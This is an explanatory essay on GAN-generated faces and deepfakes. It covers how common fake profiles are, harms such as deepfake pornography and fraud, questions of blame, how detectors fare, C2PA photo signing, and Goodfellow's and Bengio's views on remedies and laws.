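StyleGAN's portraits always have the eyes in the same place, which makes it possible to count them. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, used this to search the profile pictures of 254,275 accounts active on Twitter on June 1, 2023. Software picked out 1,181 pictures with eyes in roughly the right position, and two of the researchers then examined each one. They agreed that 54 were highly likely to be GAN faces and that 113 were at least likely to be.

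Yang and colleagues estimate that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts use GAN-generated faces, or between 8,500 and 17,900 accounts a day among about 40 million daily users. They treat this as a minimum because their method misses tilted or stretched pictures and faces made by other kinds of model. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues used a different method on nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found that 0.052% were AI-generated. The two estimates are close enough to make the order of magnitude believable.

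Yang and colleagues also studied 1,420 accounts already known to use GAN-generated faces. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, reposted material from the same few sources, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Another 246 replied to strangers with forged screenshots of Elon Musk's posts that led to scam websites. Some of the 1,420 accounts came from a volunteer who hunts for networks of fake accounts, so the collection can't be used to estimate how fake accounts in general divide between scams and politics.

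GAN faces were rare among ordinary accounts and common among organized operations. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) reported that more than two-thirds of the covert influence networks Meta removed that year included accounts with likely GAN faces. They added that the faces did not help the networks evade Meta, which looks for suspicious behavior and gives little weight to photographs. This is Meta's assessment of its own work, and it covers only the networks that Meta caught.

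### The harm, then and now

Most of the early harm came from pornography. In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December, and 96% of them were pornographic. Nearly all of the pornographic videos were on nine websites dedicated to deepfake pornography. On the five sites they analyzed in detail, every person depicted was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. Four of the sites had more than 134 million views in total.

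The 96% is probably the most quoted figure about deepfakes, but it describes only videos that people openly made and shared as deepfakes. The team found them by visiting sites and channels that specialize in deepfakes and by searching others for the word "deepfake". This method misses fakes that someone passes off as genuine and those that an abuser sends privately to a victim's family. The count also excludes DeepNude's still images and doesn't record which kind of model produced each video.

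Fraud is harder to attribute to any technology. Ajder and colleagues describe a British energy firm whose chief executive wired $243,000 in March 2019 after a call from someone who sounded exactly like his boss in Germany. The firm's insurer said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording or other proof. If the voice was synthetic, a GAN may have helped produce it. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European Parliament, credits GANs with most of the recent improvement in cloned voices.

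These figures are seven years old and give little idea of the volume now. The tools have also become easier to use. In early 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualized images. They only had to type a request, whereas DeepNude's customers had to find and install a program. According to Goodfellow, GANs contributed little to text-prompted generators, so a GAN was probably not the main model behind the Grok images.

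### Weighing the blame

GANs are most clearly responsible for deepfakes that show invented faces. In 2019, StyleGAN could generate unlimited photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist, and no other method could match it. Yang and colleagues point out that the code was public and that websites gave the faces to people with no technical skill. Nightingale and Farid considered this easy access the most serious threat, and questioned the practice of releasing such code without restriction. But diffusion models overtook GANs about two and a half years after StyleGAN appeared, so as a rough estimate, GANs made these faces available a few years earlier than they would otherwise have been.

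Every generative model aims to produce output that resembles the real thing, so another objection to GANs, that the generator learns by fooling an opponent, is weaker than it sounds. The autoencoder of 2017, which learned to reproduce one particular woman's face as exactly as it could, was much closer to the eventual harm than anything in the mathematics of 2014.

Face swapping would almost certainly have happened without GANs. People first swapped faces by hand, in programs such as Photoshop, and the version that made face swapping notorious did not use a GAN. Some of the most successful political fakes used no AI at all. In May 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. A copy on one Facebook page got over 2.2 million views within 48 hours.

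President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address, and his odd appearance led many people to call it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as a sign that something was wrong with him. The video may have been genuine, since forensic analysis found no evidence of manipulation and the government said Bongo had had a stroke. GANs bear some indirect responsibility for this kind of suspicion because they helped make convincing fakes plausible, but news coverage of deepfakes does too.

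The long history of photo fakery is a poor excuse for a new tool that makes it much easier. DeepNude's creator said that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. Vice estimated that even a skilled editor would need several minutes per picture, whereas the app took 30 seconds and required no skill. Van Huijstee and colleagues accept that doctored images are old, but argue that this view of deepfakes overlooks how online platforms, and the disinformation already on them, increase the effect.

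He also said that if he didn't build it, someone else would within a year. That may be true, but he still chose to train a general-purpose image converter on more than 10,000 photographs of naked women and sell the result. Pix2pix did not require him to do either, and the 2014 paper was even further removed from DeepNude. Van Huijstee and colleagues assign duties to the companies that provide deepfake technology, the people who misuse it and the platforms that spread the results. On that view, the heaviest responsibility on the technical side lies with whoever turns a method into a tool and releases it to the public, which was DeepNude's creator in his case and Nvidia in the case of StyleGAN.

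GANs account for a shrinking share of new deepfakes. Li and colleagues report that diffusion models now lead in face swapping, both in realism and in preserving the identity of the person whose face is used.

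## What have the authors said about misuse, and how have the remedies fared?

Two of the 2014 paper's eight authors, Goodfellow and Bengio, have taken public positions on fake images, and neither spoke for the other six. Goodfellow has mostly discussed how viewers can cope by doubting images and checking where they came from. Bengio has backed laws that put duties on the people and companies who make and spread deepfakes.

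### Getting used to doubt

Goodfellow spoke about fake video at a conference on November 7, 2017, five days after the deepfakes forum opened on Reddit. In an interview there, reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017), he said it had been "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could rely on video as evidence. He thought GANs were speeding up what people could already do in Photoshop, and that society, which had once managed without photographs and video in its news, might have to get used to that again.

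Three months later he was running a Google team that worked to make machine learning more secure. He told MIT Technology Review that earlier waves of technologists had treated security as an afterthought and given attackers a big head start. He did not expect a purely technological solution to fakery. He suggested teaching children critical thinking through speech and debate classes, where they learn how people construct misleading claims.

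People did once get their news without video, but they were not also surrounded by convincing false video. Debate training may help someone question the story attached to a picture, but it is unlikely to help much in judging whether the picture is real, since Gray and colleagues' short training course only brought ordinary people up to chance at spotting fake faces. Doubt also does harm, as the coup attempt in Gabon suggests. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake.

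In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Goodfellow predicted a "bumpy cultural transition". He said he was much more worried about the next few years than about the world 20 years on, when he expected most people to know not to believe something just because they saw a video of it. In November 2025 he told Bauman that AI fakes could be good enough to be really hard to tell from the real thing.

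### Why a trusted detector can backfire

The obvious technical remedy is software that recognizes fakes. Goodfellow told Fridman that nobody would ever be able to tell for certain from a photo's pixels whether it was real, and that relying too much on detectors could be dangerous. If a fake gets past a good detector, people will find it more credible than if there were no detector.

Suppose that 1% of images are fake and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake ones. Out of 100,000 images, 1,000 are fake and 99,000 are real:

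| | Detector passes it | Detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 94,050 | 4,950 |
| Fake images | 50 | 950 |

Only 50 of the 94,100 images that pass are fake, or about 0.05%. Before the test, a viewer had reason to give any image a 1% chance of being fake. Afterward, the viewer has reason to be about 19 times more confident in an image that passed, and the 50 fakes benefit from that confidence as much as the real photographs do. (The flags are less informative. Only about 16% of flagged images are fake, because there are so many more real images to get wrong.)

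The calculation also assumes that the people making fakes don't test them first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* that a malicious user usually needs only one image and can pick one that happens to pass. At a 95% detection rate, someone who makes 100 fakes can expect about five to pass. If every faker did this, all 1,000 fakes in circulation would pass, and an image that passed would have a 1.05% chance of being fake. Passing would then be no evidence that an image was real, but viewers who trusted the test would still believe that the chance of a fake was 0.05%.

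The assumed 1% may be far too low for popular material. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, probably the best-known expert in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If half were fake, 5% of the images that pass the same detector would be fake, even if nobody tested their fakes in advance.

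### How detectors have done

Early results in detecting fakes were encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half from Progressive GAN, then tested it on the output of other generators. They measured its average precision, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every fake as more suspicious than every real image and about 50% if it guesses. One version scored 99.6% on StyleGAN, 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which was released after they wrote the paper, and a lower 84.5% on BigGAN.

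The generators apparently left a common fingerprint. They all built pictures by repeatedly enlarging and filtering a small grid, and most of their images contained faint periodic patterns that real photographs lack. Blurring and compressing some of the training pictures usually helped the classifier recognize images from generators it had never seen, and made it more robust to the processing images go through online.

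Wang and colleagues deliberately put "for now" in their title, noting that no GAN had reached the equilibrium of its game, where fakes would become indistinguishable from real images, but that this could change. Their detector did no better than chance on faces altered with a Photoshop tool. A few months later, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, two of whom worked with the Dutch police, tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images. They concluded in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real-world use.

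The best test on fakes that have actually circulated is *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. A team then labeled each item by tracing its source, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

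They measured nine open-source detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5. The detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data from their original publications, but scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the 2024 material.

The detectors did poorly partly because the technology had changed. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, and further training on recent examples cut the gap to about 5%. But videos in which only some of the faces were fake remained difficult even after retraining. Background music, which deepfake makers often add, made retrained audio detectors miss many more fakes.

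Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. The best was right 78% of the time on video and 89% on audio. The audio figure overstates accuracy because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The three best image detectors caught between 64% and 79% of the fakes. They rarely flagged real photographs, and 97% to 99% of the images they flagged were fake.

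The most accurate of the three missed 21% of fakes, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of real images. If 1% of images were fake, an image it didn't flag would have about a 0.22% chance of being fake, four times the figure in the example above. These results may overstate the detector's errors, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The 90% that Chandra and colleagues give as a minimum for human analysts is also less certain than it looks, because they inferred it from how often their labelers agreed, and labelers can agree on a wrong answer.

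These results are from December 2024, and both detectors and generators have improved since. Farid's recent statements suggest that detectors have not gained an advantage over generators. In 2018, while working on a method that looked for the slight changes in facial color caused by breathing, he told MIT Technology Review that defenders were "fundamentally in a weak position" because GANs would adapt. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that deepfakes were now evading tools he had created. WBUR, the original broadcaster, adds on its page *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images and video.

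Farid has not given up on forensics. *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) describes his method, which includes checking whether shadows and reflections are physically consistent. This check does not depend on any one generator's fingerprint. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of a New York Times profile, reports that Farid has begun to fail his own tests of telling real from fake but remains confident in his full investigations. But those investigations take time, and he told his students that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," because by then the public may have accepted the fake.

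That leaves detectors useful for sorting large volumes of material and for investigations that are not urgent. Goodfellow similarly predicted in 2019 that detection systems would make estimates behind the scenes but might not be fit for definitive analysis in court.

### Signed photographs

Goodfellow put more hope in provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from. He told Fridman to imagine every phone cryptographically signing everything it produced. The phone would hold a secret number, the private key, in its hardware. When it took a photo, it would compute a short digest of the file and sign the digest with the key. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature, and changing even one pixel would make the check fail.

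A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key signed that exact file but not, as Goodfellow acknowledged, that the scene was real. A signing camera pointed at a good enough screen will produce a signed photograph of a fake. He also thought that a state security agency could plant its own key or extract one from a chip, but that signatures would make faking much harder for anyone with fewer resources. A missing signature proves very little, because most genuine photographs don't have one.

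He said that a startup, Truepic, was already working on the problem. In 2021 Truepic joined Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others in founding the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard is called C2PA. The standard attaches a signed history to a file, including any edits made with compatible software, and AI companies can use it to mark their output as artificial. Leica released the first camera with C2PA in 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phones, from 2025, attach C2PA data to every picture taken with their built-in camera app.

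The standard has already had the kind of failure Goodfellow anticipated, although no state agency was involved. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that a camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture from another source.

More commonly, the record is lost before it reaches the viewer. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and only in the description, where few people would look. Signing at the camera has come further than Goodfellow's critics might have expected, but it helps a newspaper's picture desk much more than a person scrolling through a feed.

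### Bengio's letter and the laws since

In February 2024 Bengio signed *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an open letter that, as Tong reported for Reuters, the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch had put together. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) uses a narrower definition of deepfakes than the usual one, covering only fakes that are non-consensual or grossly misleading and leaving out obvious satire. It makes three demands:

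1. Governments should fully criminalize deepfake child pornography, even when the children are fictional.
2. Anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes, or knowingly helps to spread them, should face criminal penalties.
3. Software developers and distributors should have to prevent their products from creating harmful deepfakes, and should be liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around.

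The third demand is the most far-reaching, since it would apply to a company like Nvidia as well as to the maker of an app like DeepNude. It is unclear how it would apply to published models, which anyone can retrain to remove their safeguards. A strict reading could make it risky to release any capable image generator as open code, while a looser one might exempt the general-purpose tools that people adapt for abuse. The letter says only that such laws need not be excessively burdensome "if designed wisely".

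Bengio's signature commits him to the letter's demands, but the letter says signers may not share every reason listed below them. One of those reasons is that cameras can put tamper-proof seals on their pictures, which is Goodfellow's proposal. The letter does not mention GANs, and neither BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes* nor Tong's report quotes Bengio on them, so the letter is not evidence that he feels responsible for deepfakes as an author of the GAN paper. BetaKit also lists Jeff Clune and Gillian Hadfield, who hold CIFAR AI chairs, among the signers.

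Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported that the United States then had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That requirement was not yet in force when people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of women in early 2026.

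The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with lighter duties for evident art and satire. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers whose systems were already on the market more time to add the marks.

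The American law meets part of the letter's second demand, but only for one kind of image. The European rule requires developers to label fakes but not to prevent them. Neither law makes developers generally liable for weak safeguards.

Labels, public skepticism and signed photographs address deception, so they also do little for the victims of deepfake pornography. A woman can be humiliated by a picture even when viewers know it is fake. Goodfellow and Bengio differ most in emphasis here. Goodfellow's main concern in these interviews is whether people can still know what is true. The letter Bengio signed covers that too, but it begins with sexual abuse and calls for laws to stop the fakes from being made. The two positions are compatible, but the letter's approach is more useful for this kind of harm.

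Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts. The 2026 edition says that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. It also warns that skilled users can often remove watermarks and labels. This is the group's assessment, not a personal statement by Bengio, but it somewhat supports his preference for not relying on viewers alone.

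### Care in releasing models

Developers can also give forensic researchers time to prepare before a model is released. Before Nvidia released StyleGAN3 in 2021, it worked with forensic researchers in a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers received generated images in advance and could test their detectors on them. The StyleGAN3 paper acknowledged that removing telltale flaws from video could make fakes more deceptive.

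This takes a developer little effort, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it can help with more than one model, since a detector trained on one GAN often recognized images from related GANs. The benefit is temporary, however, because users can alter a published model and new kinds of generator appear. It also doesn't address misuse that works without deceiving anyone.

People who build detection tools also have to be careful about what they release. A published detector can replace a GAN's discriminator and help train better fakes. Chandra and colleagues worried that their collection could help people evade detection, so they restricted access to verified researchers until May 2027. They expect that by then generators will have advanced so far beyond the fakes of 2024 that the collection will be much less useful to attackers.

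### Fake evidence in court

In 2025 CIFAR set up a research network on synthetic evidence in courts, with $700,000 over two years. Courts suit forensic methods better than social media does, because a judge can wait for a full investigation and can ask who recorded a file and how it reached the court, but errors are also more serious there. The best commercial video detector in Chandra and colleagues' test was wrong about more than one video in five, which is a good reason to follow Goodfellow's advice and not treat a detector's result as proof. The network's funding runs into 2027, so it is too early to judge whether it can give courts something more reliable.
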